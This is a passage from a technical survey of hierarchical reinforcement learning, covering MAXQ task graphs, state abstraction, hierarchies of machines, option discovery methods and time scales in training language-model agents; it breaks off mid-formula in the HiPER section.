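An agent may perform a whole task badly even if it performs every subtask as well as possible. Dietterich shows this with a robot that has to get from a left-hand room to a goal in the right-hand room, with a reward of −1 per move. Two doors connect the rooms. Once through a door, the robot is two moves from the goal if it used the upper door and six if it used the lower one. The designer defines an Exit subtask, which ends when the robot goes through either door, and gives both endings a pseudo-reward of 0.

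Suppose the robot needs two moves to get through the lower door and six more to reach its destination, or four moves to get through the upper door and two more to reach its destination. Exit learns to use the lower door because it is closer, so the whole trip takes eight moves instead of six.

The robot's policy is recursively optimal, meaning each subtask's policy is the best one given the policies of the subtasks below it. It is not hierarchically optimal, because the task graph allows another policy with a higher total reward. Even a hierarchically optimal policy may be worse than the best policy for the MDP, since the task graph can exclude the best policy.

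MAXQ-Q is only guaranteed to find a recursively optimal policy. Dietterich accepts this weaker result because it lets the agent learn a subtask without considering why the parent task called it. The robot can use the same Exit policy wherever the goal is. To choose the best door for the whole trip, the Exit policy would have to depend on the goal's location, and the robot would have to learn separate values for each location.

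The designer can correct the robot's choice by setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one. Exit then compares −4 − 2 = −6 with −2 − 6 = −8 and uses the upper door. But these numbers come from the solution to the rest of the task, so they would be wrong if the goal moved. Dean and Lin had proposed starting with guesses and revising them each time the agent solves the whole task. Their method converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the task repeatedly may take as long as solving it without a hierarchy.

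Poor definitions can do more serious damage. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the designer lets the subtask for reaching the goal count leaving the right-hand room as a success. From most positions a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back and forth between the rooms forever. Dietterich reports that such mistakes are easy to make.

### State abstraction

State abstraction means ignoring parts of the state that do not matter to a subtask. Dietterich's *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of walking from the bedroom to the kitchen, which doesn't require thinking about where the car is.

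Ignoring the wrong thing can make a problem impossible to learn, as Dayan and Hinton warned about their higher-level managers. Dietterich identifies five conditions under which it is safe, and he proves that MAXQ-Q still converges to a recursively optimal policy when they hold:

- **A detail has no effect within a subtask.** The passenger's position and destination do not change how the taxi should drive to Red, so Navigate(Red) can ignore them.
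- **A detail has no effect on a primitive action's expected reward.** Every move has a reward of −1, so the agent can store one number for "north" instead of one for each of the 500 states.
- **A subtask leads to the same result from many starting states.** Wherever the taxi starts, it is at the passenger's original location when Get ends. To predict what remains to be done after Get, Root needs only that location and the destination, which makes 16 combinations.
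- **A child's end always completes its parent.** When Put ends successfully, so does Root. Nothing remains to be done, so the completion value is always 0.
- **A subtask cannot run in a state.** Put can't run while the passenger is outside the taxi, so the agent needs no completion value for calling Put in those states.

The savings in the taxi problem are large:

| Values stored for | Without state abstraction | With state abstraction |
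|---|---|---|
| Rewards of primitive actions | 3,000 | 8 |
| Navigate | 8,000 | 400 |
| Get | 1,000 | 104 |
| Put | 1,000 | 104 |
| Root | 1,000 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

Ordinary Q-learning needs 3,000 values, one for each of the six actions in each state. MAXQ therefore needs more than four times as much memory as a method with no hierarchy unless it can ignore irrelevant details.

The saving for Get requires γ = 1 (no discounting). A taxi that starts farther away takes longer to collect the passenger, so with discounting, the later delivery is worth less when Root calls Get. Root's values would then have to depend on the taxi's starting square, which would increase their number from 16 to 400.

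The fuel version shows another limit. Fuel shouldn't affect how the taxi drives to a location, because no choice of route within Navigate can refill the tank. But the taxi gets a reward of −20 when it runs out of fuel during a move, and Navigate can't predict this penalty without the fuel level. Dietterich has the designer assign the penalty to Root, which chooses when to refuel.

### Learning to drive the taxi

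Dietterich tested MAXQ-Q on a harder version of the taxi problem. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. Once the taxi has picked up the passenger and moved one square away, the passenger changes destination with probability 0.3. He tuned the settings separately for each method and averaged the results over 100 runs.

MAXQ-Q did better than ordinary Q-learning at the start because the task graph rules out many foolish actions, such as trying to put the passenger down during Navigate. But without state abstraction, it took longer than ordinary Q-learning to reach a good policy. With state abstraction, it reached the best performance the task graph allows after about 40,000 steps, about half as many as ordinary Q-learning needed for the same performance.

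Ordinary Q-learning then kept improving until it reached optimal performance, which MAXQ-Q could not do. When the passenger changed destination, the MAXQ taxi first finished driving to the old one because its Navigate subroutine ends only on arrival.

A second test used a problem devised by Leslie Kaelbling, in which an agent travels between random squares of a ten-by-ten maze by way of 12 landmarks. MAXQ-Q with state abstraction learned about three times as fast as ordinary Q-learning and needed 6,171 values instead of 40,000. Without state abstraction, MAXQ-Q needed 12,760 values but learned much more slowly than ordinary Q-learning, so having fewer values to learn is not enough to make a hierarchy faster.

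### Acting without finishing subtasks

The taxi can avoid the drive to the old destination if it is allowed to abandon a subtask before finishing it. Before every primitive action, the agent starts again at Root, searches every path down the task graph and takes the primitive action at the end of the path with the highest total value. Dietterich calls this non-hierarchical execution and proves that it never lowers the value of any state if the stored values are correct. It applies the idea behind the interruption theorem to every level at once.

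With this change, the taxi turned towards the new destination at once and performed optimally. In the landmark maze, the agent saved about one move per trip on average. Ordinary Q-learning eventually found routes about one move shorter still, so the task graph can rule out better routes even when the agent reconsiders at every step.

The agent can't easily learn this way from the beginning, because Get has to finish before the agent can learn what calling it from Root leads to. But an agent that always finishes its subtasks gets little practice choosing what to do partway through one. For example, Put normally starts where the taxi has just picked up the passenger, so the agent rarely learns what Putdown would do elsewhere.

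Dietterich therefore let the taxi act for up to 500 steps before returning to Root, and reduced this limit by 10 after each trial until it reached 1. Performance dropped as the taxi entered unfamiliar situations, but it quickly recovered and surpassed that of the version that always finished its subtasks. The shift required no extra exploration.

These results do not include the computation needed to search the whole graph before every action. In Kaelbling's own method for the landmark maze, the agent reconsiders only when it crosses from one landmark's region into another's. Dietterich left it to future research to find signals for reconsidering that take similarly little computation in tasks that do not involve travelling through space.

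### Hierarchies of abstract machines

A designer who knows what counts as finishing a task and something about how to do it can write part of the program directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell call their version of this idea a hierarchy of abstract machines (HAM). *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines by Leveraging Internal Transitions* describes a HAM as a partial policy that the agent learns to complete optimally.

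Each machine is a small program with four kinds of internal state. An action state carries out a primitive action, a call state runs another machine, a stop state returns control to the caller, and a choice state leaves the next step for the agent to learn. For example, a machine that repeatedly chooses between "right" and "down" rules out every policy that ever goes left or up.

Parr and Russell prove that a HAM running in an MDP produces an SMDP whose only decisions are at the choice states. Their learning method converges to the best policy the machines allow, so it achieves hierarchical optimality.

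Parr and Russell tested their HAM agent in a maze with about 3,600 states, where hallways full of obstacles connect a series of intersections. The agent's top machine chooses a direction at each intersection. The machines below it choose whether to get past an obstacle by following a wall or by backing away and trying again. The HAM agent took 270,000 learning steps to reach a level of performance that ordinary Q-learning reached after 9,000,000. Parr and Russell point out that this speed reflects the knowledge they put into the machines.

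Dietterich rebuilt most of this knowledge as a MAXQ task graph, and his agent learned about ten times as fast as ordinary Q-learning. It stored 52,043 values, compared with fewer than 16,704 for ordinary Q-learning, because almost everything in the maze state is relevant. Compact storage therefore can't explain the faster learning, which most likely came from the restrictions in the graph. The exact ratio means little because the two agents explored differently and Dietterich chose the MAXQ agent's starting values carefully.

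Parr's machine for backing away did not translate directly into MAXQ. It takes one step back and then five steps sideways, however far the agent gets. A HAM can count these steps in its internal states, but a MAXQ subtask has no internal states and can end only because the world has changed. Dietterich therefore had to replace the five steps with a goal of moving at least three squares sideways. To end a subtask after a fixed time, the designer would have to add a counter to the state, as with a timeout for a Markov option.

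Later researchers used the same calling structure to describe what an agent should achieve. In a reward machine, each transition between internal states represents reaching a subgoal. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues let these machines call one another and treat each call as a subtask the agent can solve separately.

### Call depth and duration

A subtask's call depth does not match its duration, although depth looks like a natural measure of level because a task graph places every subtask below its caller. Navigate and Pickup are both children of Get, so they have the same depth, but Pickup always takes one step while Navigate takes as many as the drive requires. Pickup and "north" both take one step, although Pickup is two calls below Root and "north" is three.

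A lower subtask can last longer than a higher one. In the worked example, Get takes two steps, the move north and the Pickup, while Navigate(Blue), which is one level lower and called by Put, takes seven. Depth limits duration only within a single chain of calls, where a subtask can't outlast its caller because it stops when the caller ends.

Dietterich notes that his results also hold when the primitive actions at the bottom of the graph are hand-coded subroutines that last several time steps.

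Call depth also depends on how the programmer draws the graph. A programmer could leave out Get and Put and let Root call Navigate, Pickup and Putdown directly. The taxi could still take the same route and pick up the passenger at the same moment, but Navigate would be one call below Root instead of two.

MAXQ cannot choose between these graphs. The programmer supplies the graph, the termination predicates and the pseudo-rewards, and the agent learns only the policies and their values. Dietterich compares this with belief networks, diagrams of how uncertain facts depend on one another, which people drew by hand before there were methods for learning them from data. He hoped task graphs would follow the same course, and researchers have since tried to learn hierarchies from the structure of the task.

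## Finding level boundaries in the structure of a task

If the structure of a task reveals the boundaries between subtasks, an agent could find them by exploring and build its options around them, so nobody would have to draw a task graph by hand. Researchers call this option discovery.

The agent also needs a definition of good structure, which Klissarov and colleagues say is still unclear. They judge a hierarchy by its benefits, such as better exploration, faster learning about which decisions led to a reward, and reusable skills. Most discovery methods look for features that tend to accompany these benefits, such as doorways, instead of measuring the benefits directly. A smaller group of methods defines a benefit exactly, such as shorter planning time, and searches for the options that improve it most.

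*Temporal Abstraction in RL*, a set of lecture slides, lists several kinds of state that could make useful subgoals, including states where reward rises steeply, states that agents visit often only when they succeed, states where certain variables change, and states between densely connected regions.

### Bottleneck states

A bottleneck is a small set of states that an agent must pass through to reach a larger region. A doorway is a bottleneck, and so is picking up the key that opens the next level of a video game.

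Most methods for finding bottlenecks treat the task as a graph. Each state is a node, and an edge joins two states if the agent can get from one to the other in a single step. Şimşek and Barto proposed scoring each state v by its betweenness, which measures how often the state lies on shortest paths between other states:

b(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and the sum runs over all pairs of states other than v. Suppose two rooms of 5 by 5 cells share a wall with a doorway one cell wide at its midpoint. Every path between the rooms uses the doorway, so its score is 625 (25 × 25) if each pair of cells counts once. A corner cell at the far end of a room scores less than 3. The cells on either side of the doorway score slightly more than the doorway itself because they also lie on paths within their own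 rooms, so even a clear bottleneck spans a few cells.

Q-Cut, a method by Menache and colleagues, finds a boundary between states instead of scoring them. It separates the states into a group containing the start and a group containing the goal, so that the total probability of transitions from the first group to the second is as small as possible. The states just across the boundary become subgoals. Q-Cut needs a graph of the whole task, but the later method L-Cut builds a small graph from the states visited in one episode.

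McGovern and Barto had earlier looked for bottlenecks, states that appear on successful runs but not on unsuccessful ones. Klissarov and colleagues point out that someone must first classify each run as a success or failure, so these bottlenecks depend on a particular goal. Stolle and Precup avoided this by looking for states that an agent visits repeatedly while solving many different tasks.

Bottleneck methods mostly produce one layer of options. Evans and Şimşek (2023) obtained several layers, each operating at a different time scale, by grouping densely connected states into clusters. Of the bottleneck methods, this one comes closest to finding levels of control in the task itself. But most of these methods need an explicit graph of discrete states, which is hard to build for a large or continuous task.

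### Options from the graph Laplacian

The graph Laplacian is a matrix that describes how states are connected. In its simplest form it is

L = D − A

where A has a 1 for each pair of neighbouring states and a 0 everywhere else, and D has each state's number of neighbours on its diagonal. An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one for each state, that L multiplies by a single factor, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is small, the numbers change gradually between neighbouring states. If it is large, they change abruptly.

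A corridor of three cells has the eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3, with eigenvectors (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1) respectively.

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, use each eigenvector e to define a reward for moving from s to s′:

r(s, s′) = e[s′] − e[s]

An eigenoption is an option that learns to maximize this reward and stops where it can gain no more. Each eigenvector gives two eigenoptions, one for each sign. In the corridor, (1, 0, −1) rewards every step to the left, so its option ends in the left-hand cell, and reversing the signs gives an option for going right. These options take up to two steps. The eigenvector (1, −2, 1) gives an option that goes from the middle to either end, and its reverse goes from either end to the middle, so both take one step. Larger eigenvalues tend to give shorter options.

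In a four-room grid, the first eigenoptions led to individual rooms, and the fifth was the first to end at the entrance to a doorway. In an open 10-by-10 grid with no doorways, the method still found options for going to the corners, and the fourth option ended about twice as often as the second.

Machado and colleagues measured how well options helped a randomly acting agent explore, using diffusion time, the expected number of steps needed to get from one random state to another. Adding only a few eigenoptions increased diffusion time, while adding many greatly reduced it. With few options, the agent keeps returning to the same places because one option can undo dozens of primitive actions. The pattern was similar when the agent learned to reach a goal in the opposite corner, and the best results came with 64 options.

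Options for reaching doorways made diffusion time longer in the four rooms because the agent kept moving from room to room and seldom reached the outer corners. Yet options for reaching hallways had made planning much faster in Sutton and colleagues' four-room experiments. A planner can ignore unhelpful options, but an agent acting at random spends time on every option it chooses. The best place for a boundary therefore depends on whether the hierarchy is for planning or exploration.

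Listing every state is impossible in most video games, so Machado and colleagues also tried a version that works from samples of a game's memory. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, one option scored 28 points without using the game's reward. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal because the method produced 1,024 options per game and they examined all of them to find the ones with a clear purpose.

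*Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023) extends the idea to neural networks. According to Klissarov and colleagues' summary, an option ends with a fixed probability at each step. The designer sets that probability, so the Laplacian determines where an option heads but not how long it lasts.

### Options that minimize planning time

A precise criterion can replace intuitions about doorways. In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) count the iterations of value iteration needed to bring every value within a chosen error of the correct one. They study how to choose a fixed number of options to minimize the iterations, and how to find the smallest set of options that keeps the iterations within a fixed limit.

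The search has to restrict which options are allowed, because otherwise the best choice is a single option that contains the optimal policy for the whole task. Jinnai and colleagues therefore use point options, each of which starts in exactly one state and ends in exactly one state. They also assume that the planner already has the option models, and they do not count the computation needed to produce them.

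Even with this restriction, both problems are NP-hard, so an algorithm that always solved either one quickly could be used to solve a large class of difficult problems quickly too. The proof uses one of these, set cover, which is the problem of deciding whether a given number of subsets can together include every element of a larger set. For example, {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} together cover the numbers from 1 to 5.

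To turn this into a planning problem, Jinnai and colleagues create a state for each number and a state for each subset. The agent can move from a number to any subset that contains it, and from a subset it can reach the goal in two more steps. The numbers are therefore three steps from the goal, so a planner with only primitive actions needs three iterations to compute their values correctly.

Adding a point option from the subset {1, 2, 3} straight to the goal makes the value of that subset correct after one iteration and the values of 1, 2 and 3 correct after two. A second option from {3, 4, 5} does the same for the remaining numbers, 4 and 5. Two options are enough to finish planning in two iterations exactly when two subsets cover all the numbers, so a fast method for choosing options would also solve set cover quickly.

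Even approximating the smallest set of options is difficult. When actions are deterministic, Jinnai and colleagues can find a set at most about log n times larger than the smallest one, where n is the size of the problem, and no fast method can do substantially better unless P = NP. When outcomes are uncertain, an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP implies that no fast method can guarantee a much better result than returning every candidate option. Jinnai and colleagues' algorithms take more computation than solving the original task, so they are useful for checking other methods but not for saving time on a single task.

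One such check supports using bottlenecks as level boundaries. In an 11-by-11 grid of four rooms, the best point options started close to the states with the highest betweenness. Options based on betweenness were nearly as good, especially when there were few options. The comparison favored the betweenness options, however, because the researchers tried every subset of four such options and reported the best.

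The boundaries can also depend on the number of options. In a six-state example, the best single option starts in state 5, but the best pair starts in states 2 and 4, so an agent that keeps its best single option and adds another cannot reach the best pair. Someone has to choose how many options to allow before using this criterion to locate any of them.

The result also applies to a particular goal. Klissarov and colleagues describe Average Options (Ivanov et al., 2025), a method that instead minimizes the average planning distance over many starts and goals in the same environment. That problem is also NP-hard, but good approximations exist.

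### Hierarchies that compress behaviour

Another criterion favours the hierarchy that gives the shortest description of what an agent should do across a set of tasks. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) divide a graph into regions and give the agent an option for each way of leaving a region. They then calculate how much information it takes to specify the shortest path for every task.

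Suppose an agent often walks ten cells through a room to the same doorway, and each cell allows four moves. Choosing among four moves takes 2 bits, so specifying the path takes 20 bits. Without options, specifying the path in each of 100 tasks takes 2,000 bits.

If the agent also has two options in the room, one for each exit, each task needs only one choice among six possibilities (the four moves and the two options), which takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The option's policy takes 20 bits, but the agent stores it only once, so the 100 tasks now need about 279 bits. In a task that ends inside the room, however, the options add two possibilities to every choice, so a ten-cell path takes about 26 bits instead of 20. An option is worth having if it saves more information in the tasks that use it than it adds to the others.

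Solway and colleagues prove that the hierarchy with the shortest description also makes the right behaviour easiest to find by trial and error, in that it minimizes the geometric mean of the number of attempts needed. They compared four ways of dividing a grid of rooms. Dividing it at the doorways was best, with a mean of 685 attempts, while the worst division had a mean of 65,947. In a separate simulation, an agent with options for reaching corners learned much more slowly than an agent with no options.

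The same method works for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The best hierarchy has three regions, one for each position of the largest disk. The method finds these regions without any prior information that the largest disk is important. That disk matters because it can move only when all the other disks are out of the way, which makes its moves bottlenecks in the graph of possible positions.

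The boundaries are not always unique. When two paths are equally short, Solway and colleagues have to pick one, and for some graphs this arbitrary choice slightly changed the best division. In the rooms, it sometimes separated a single cell near the middle of a room from the cells around it. The researchers treat this as a nuisance and choose paths that reflect the average pattern of use.

### How people divide a task

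Solway and colleagues then tested whether people discover the same divisions. In the first of four experiments, forty participants learned the layout of a town with ten locations without seeing a map. On each trial, they saw one location and had to pick out its three neighbours. After this training, they chose where to put a bus stop to help them make deliveries between random locations. Two locations formed a bottleneck between the halves of the town. After adjustment for chance, participants made one of these their first choice 4.4 times as often as the other locations.

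The bus stop may have prompted people to look for a central place, so the next two experiments left it out. In the second experiment, ten participants learned another town and had to name, in any order, all the locations on a shortest path. They tended to name the bottleneck first. In the third, 21 participants judged whether a location was on the shortest path between two others, and they gave correct answers faster when it was the bottleneck.

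The fourth experiment used the Tower of Hanoi. Some problems had two solutions of the same length, one crossing a single boundary between regions and the other crossing two. Of 35 participants, 17 chose the solution with one crossing more often, and seven chose the one with two more often.

This is good evidence that people plan around bottlenecks, even in a puzzle that involves no travel. It is weaker evidence for compression, because betweenness would also identify the bottlenecks in these towns. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* proposes instead that people weigh the usefulness of a division against the computation it requires. This account is closer to deliberation cost than to description length.

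### Near-decomposability and separate time scales

Bottlenecks often separate fast events from slow ones. For example, an agent may move around a room many times before it leaves. Simon and Ando studied systems with this property in *Aggregation of variables in dynamic systems* (1961), long before options existed. A system is nearly decomposable if its parts form groups with strong connections within them and very weak connections between them. Simon and Ando showed that such a system behaves like a set of independent groups combined with a simpler system that has one variable per group.

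A small example shows how this could produce levels. There are two buildings, each with two rooms, and each room has two cells. At every step, the agent moves

- to a random cell in the other room of the same building with probability a
- to a random cell in the other building with probability b
- to a random cell in its own room otherwise, which may be the cell it is already in.

To see how fast the agent moves between buildings, give every cell in its current building a value of +1 and every cell in the other building a value of −1. After one step, the expected value is

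(1 − b) × 1 + b × (−1) = 1 − 2b

The same factor applies at every step, so 1 − 2b is an eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. For the rooms, give the two cells of the agent's own room +1, those of the other room in the building −1, and all the cells in the other building 0. The expected value after one step is

(1 − a − b) × 1 + a × (−1) + b × 0 = 1 − 2a − b

This eigenvalue occurs twice, once for each building. Differences between cells in the same room disappear after one step, which gives four eigenvalues of 0. The remaining eigenvalue is 1, because the probabilities of the agent's possible locations always sum to 1.

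An eigenvalue close to 1 means that the agent's starting position affects its later position for many steps. For an eigenvalue λ, the time constant −1/ln λ is the number of steps that effect takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size.

| a | b | Eigenvalue for buildings | Eigenvalue for rooms | Time constant for buildings | Time constant for rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.899 | about 500 steps | about 9.4 steps |
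| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.87 | about 16 steps | about 7 steps |

When b is 0.001, the levels have very different timescales. After 40 steps, the agent has a 96% chance of still being in its starting building, split almost evenly between the room where it started (49%) and the other room (47%). A planner could therefore treat each building as a single state for decisions that cover a few dozen steps and handle the rooms separately.

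With b at 0.03, there is no period when the starting room has stopped mattering but the agent is still very likely to be in the same building. After ten steps, the agent is about twice as likely to be in its starting room as in the one next door, and there is already a 23% chance that it has changed buildings. Movement between rooms and movement between buildings happen on overlapping timescales, so a planner that dealt with rooms first and buildings later would make mistakes.

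In this example, a model with two states, one for each building, predicts changes of building exactly, because the chance of leaving is the same from every cell. In a real building, the agent is more likely to leave when near the exit, so a two-state model would be an approximation. In *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, Courtois (1975) derived how the accuracy of such approximations depends on the strength of the connections between groups and on properties of the groups themselves.

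The separation does not depend on the base time step. If the modeller halves the step and adjusts the probabilities so that the agent moves much as before, both time constants double when counted in steps, and the slower one is still about 53 times as long as the faster. This is an advantage over goal horizons counted in steps, such as HIRO's.

But the eigenvalues do not determine how large the ratio must be to indicate two levels. Someone has to choose a threshold between a ratio of 53, which looks like two levels, and a ratio of a little over two, which does not. Q-Cut would hide this problem because it would return the same boundary in both cases. For a start in one building and a goal in the other, the smallest cut separates the buildings whether b is 0.001 or 0.03. With b at 0.001, that cut has a value of 0.004, compared with 0.102 for cutting off a single room. With b at 0.03, the values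 are much closer, at 0.12 and 0.16.

HEXQ, a method by Hengst that Klissarov and colleagues describe, builds a hierarchy by sorting the state variables by how often they change, with the fastest at the bottom. It then looks for exits, where a change in a fast variable cannot be explained without a slower one, and makes these the subgoals. In the taxi problem, the taxi's square changes with almost every move, while the passenger's position changes only at pickup and delivery. Driving would therefore belong below collecting and delivering, as in Dietterich's hand-drawn task graph. But a designer must first describe the state with suitable variables.

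### Behaviour and reward

The time constants depend on both the buildings and how an agent moves through them. Both rows of the table could apply to the same two buildings. An office worker might cross the courtyard between them once in a thousand steps and a courier about once in 33, so only the worker's movements would show two clear levels.

One reply is to ignore how often the agent makes each move and consider only which moves are possible. This removes the difference between the worker and the courier, but it can also remove the structure. In the eight-cell example, the agent can reach every cell from every other in one step, so the graph has equal edges between all the cells. It has no bottlenecks, and every division into groups of the same size is equally good. A finer base time step might restore the doorways by showing the cells the agent crosses on the way, but the boundaries would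 then depend on the time step.

Agents that learn the Laplacian from experience face a related problem. Most methods for approximating it assume samples from the whole state space, but an agent that has just started exploring has samples only from the states it has visited. Klissarov and colleagues say that current methods address this by gradually expanding the region the agent covers. Theophilou and Şimşek (2025) add counts of the agent's visits to each state, which improved exploration in small tasks and helped when some moves could not be reversed.

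The eigenvalues also don't depend on reward. If one of two corridors catches fire but the agent can still walk through it, the Laplacian stays the same, so an eigenoption may lead the agent into the fire. Machado and colleagues leave out reward deliberately, so that an agent can discover options before it has found any reward and then use them for many different tasks. This argument is strong if the rewards will change often or are hard to find, but much weaker if some states are always dangerous.

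Later methods again used reward to find options. Tse and colleagues (2025) replaced the Laplacian with the default representation, in which the distance between states depends on the rewards around them as well as the moves between them. Agents using options derived from its eigenvectors explored differently near regions of negative reward. In 2026, Tse and Machado proposed a way to estimate the representation's main eigenvector with a neural network. With these methods, a change in the rewards can change the options even when the possible moves between states stay the same.

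Solway and colleagues assume the agent behaves optimally and average over a set of tasks, so no single habit or goal determines the hierarchy. The result still depends on which tasks are chosen. In their examples, the set includes the shortest path between every pair of states, and a set dominated by a few popular routes could have a different best hierarchy. The experiments in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* found that the tasks and rewards people encounter can also bias the hierarchy they discover, in ways that may help or harm them on new tasks.

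### Discovery methods without a map

Some recent methods learn boundaries during training instead of finding them in a graph. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns options while the agent pursues the task reward. To keep the agent from using one option all the time or switching at every step, the method represents each option as a short list of numbers and rewards variety in the agent's choices. At every step, the agent chooses an option based on the state and the option it was just using, and a boundary occurs wherever it has learned to switch. The boundaries therefore depend on the reward for variety as well as the task. Li and colleagues report better results than strong competing methods on simulated walking tasks.

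Language models can also suggest subgoals. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentOWL, a system that learns a series of options that can call one another. If its existing options for reaching a goal have had enough training but still fail too often, a language model picks another goal that the agent can already reach and might be a useful first step. The system then adds an option for getting from there to the original goal. For example, filling a cup with water is easier once the agent is holding the cup.

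Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested AgentOWL on three difficult Atari games and on stacking blocks with a simulated robot arm. It mastered more options than the competing methods, where mastering an option meant reaching its goal in at least half of the last 100 attempts. For the games, the researchers selected a few rooms, made touching each object in them a goal, and manually ordered the goals by difficulty. The language model helped determine which options should call which others, but only after people had chosen the goals.

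## Time scales in language-model agents

In the systems described so far, a designer or a simulator sets a single base time step. A language-model agent has several possible time steps. It writes its output one token at a time, and a sequence of tokens makes up a turn. A turn often ends in a tool call, such as a web search, and some agents can delegate whole tasks to other agents. Anyone who trains such an agent by reinforcement learning has to decide which of these counts as one action.

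### Tokens, turns, tool calls and delegated jobs

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 69 papers on credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a long run earned the final reward. It describes two decision models. When a language model answers a maths problem in one go, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. When an agent uses tools over many turns, each complete response is an action, and the state also includes what the environment has sent back.

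The number of steps in a task depends on whether a step is a turn or a token. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run.

Tool calls give another way to divide the run. *Let It Flow* (2025) defines an action as all the tokens up to the next tool call or the end of the task, because most tokens have no effect outside the model. *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out that treating each token as an action also makes the steps uneven. Within a turn, each step adds one token to the state, but between turns a block of outside text arrives, such as a tool's output. This unevenness makes the value of a state harder to learn.

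Delegation adds a longer step. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the main agent can act in the environment itself, delegate a subtask with one tool call, or finish. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the main agent creates a sub-agent and gives it a subgoal, some context, a set of tools and a budget. One round for the main agent lasts from the sub-agent's creation until its report, often dozens of steps later.

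A single web search is therefore a primitive action for the sub-agent, a small part of one action for the main agent, and a series of actions for a method that trains on tokens. The definition of an option allows all three descriptions.

### ArCHer: one decision process inside another

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) combines tokens and turns in a two-level model. At the upper level, an action is a whole utterance, such as "search[queen-sized bed, black]" from an online shopping agent, and the shop's website then responds. At the lower level, each token is an action, so "search", "[" and "queen" are separate actions. The utterance ends when the model produces an end marker, so it is an option whose termination probability is 1 at that marker and 0 before it.

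Training at only one of these levels had caused problems. When each token is an action, information about the reward has to pass back through every token, and one such method took more than ten days to converge on one task. Treating each utterance as an action makes the chain much shorter, but the agent then has to find the best of an enormous number of possible utterances.

At the upper level, ArCHer uses stored experience to learn the value of whole utterances. At the lower level, it trains the model to write tokens that lead to valuable utterances, using the upper level's estimate as the reward at the end of each utterance. Only the upper level needs data from the environment. Zhou and colleagues report that ArCHer needed about a hundredth as much experience as methods that can't reuse old data, in tests with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

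In ArCHer, the lower level gets its reward from the level above, as in feudal reinforcement learning, but the upper level sets no goals. It only evaluates utterances, and the token policy selects every action. ArCHer therefore trains at two time scales without a separate planner.

### Do tokens and turns describe the same task?

Discounting can make the two descriptions inconsistent. Suppose every turn takes 2,000 tokens. With a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, a reward 64 turns away keeps about 53% of its value. With 0.99 per token, a reward one turn away keeps about two billionths. A factor of about 0.999995 per token would match 0.99 per turn, but only if every turn were 2,000 tokens long.

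Suppose an agent can finish a task in either one turn of 6,000 tokens or two turns of 500 tokens each. Discounting per turn favours the single long turn, even though it uses six times as many tokens. An SMDP with the token as its unit of time would discount each turn by its length, and so favour the two short turns. ArCHer's upper level applies the same discount to every turn, so it treats the turn as a base time step.

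Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, prove that a run has the same return whether it is described in tokens or in turns, if there is no discounting (γ = 1) and the rewards and stopping rules are the same. Under these conditions, the choice of description affects only how the agent learns.

Their method first calculates how much credit a whole turn deserves, then adjusts the credit of individual tokens:

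token credit = turn credit + b × (local estimate − average local estimate in the turn)

where b sets the size of the adjustment. If a turn's credit is 0.4, b is 1 and its three tokens have local estimates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the tokens get 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is still 0.4, so the adjustment can't change the credit for the turn as a whole. The method did better than strong competitors on search, tool-use and automation tasks.

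Ren and colleagues also measured where value estimates change in 2,048 runs of one search agent, with about eight turns each. Differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variance within a run. This percentage alone doesn't show that values change mainly at turn boundaries, because even if the estimate rose steadily with every token through eight equal turns, about 98% of the variance would lie between turns. The two runs that the researchers plotted are better evidence, since the estimates stayed fairly level within turns and moved sharply between them. That pattern is plausible for a search agent, which learns something new only when results arrive.

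### HiPER: keep or switch

A turn may be one step in a longer plan. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, use the example of an agent told to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet. It has to find the cup, clean it and put it away, and each part takes several turns. HiPER asks the language model to write three things on every turn:

- a decision to keep or switch the current subgoal
- the subgoal in words, which the model copies unchanged if it keeps it
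- an action in the environment.

One language model produces all three in that order. The subgoal works like an option, and the keep-or-switch decision replaces the termination condition. The model can write any subgoal instead of choosing from a fixed list of options. The environment action is the primitive action here, whereas ArCHer would treat it as a high-level action made of tokens.

Each of the three decisions gets separate credit. An action gets credit for improving the outcome under the current subgoal. A subgoal gets credit for the rewards collected while it lasted plus the discounted value of the state where the next subgoal begins, much as SMDP Q-learning updates an option when it ends. The credit for keeping or switching is

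A = (q − β) × (V_new − V_old)

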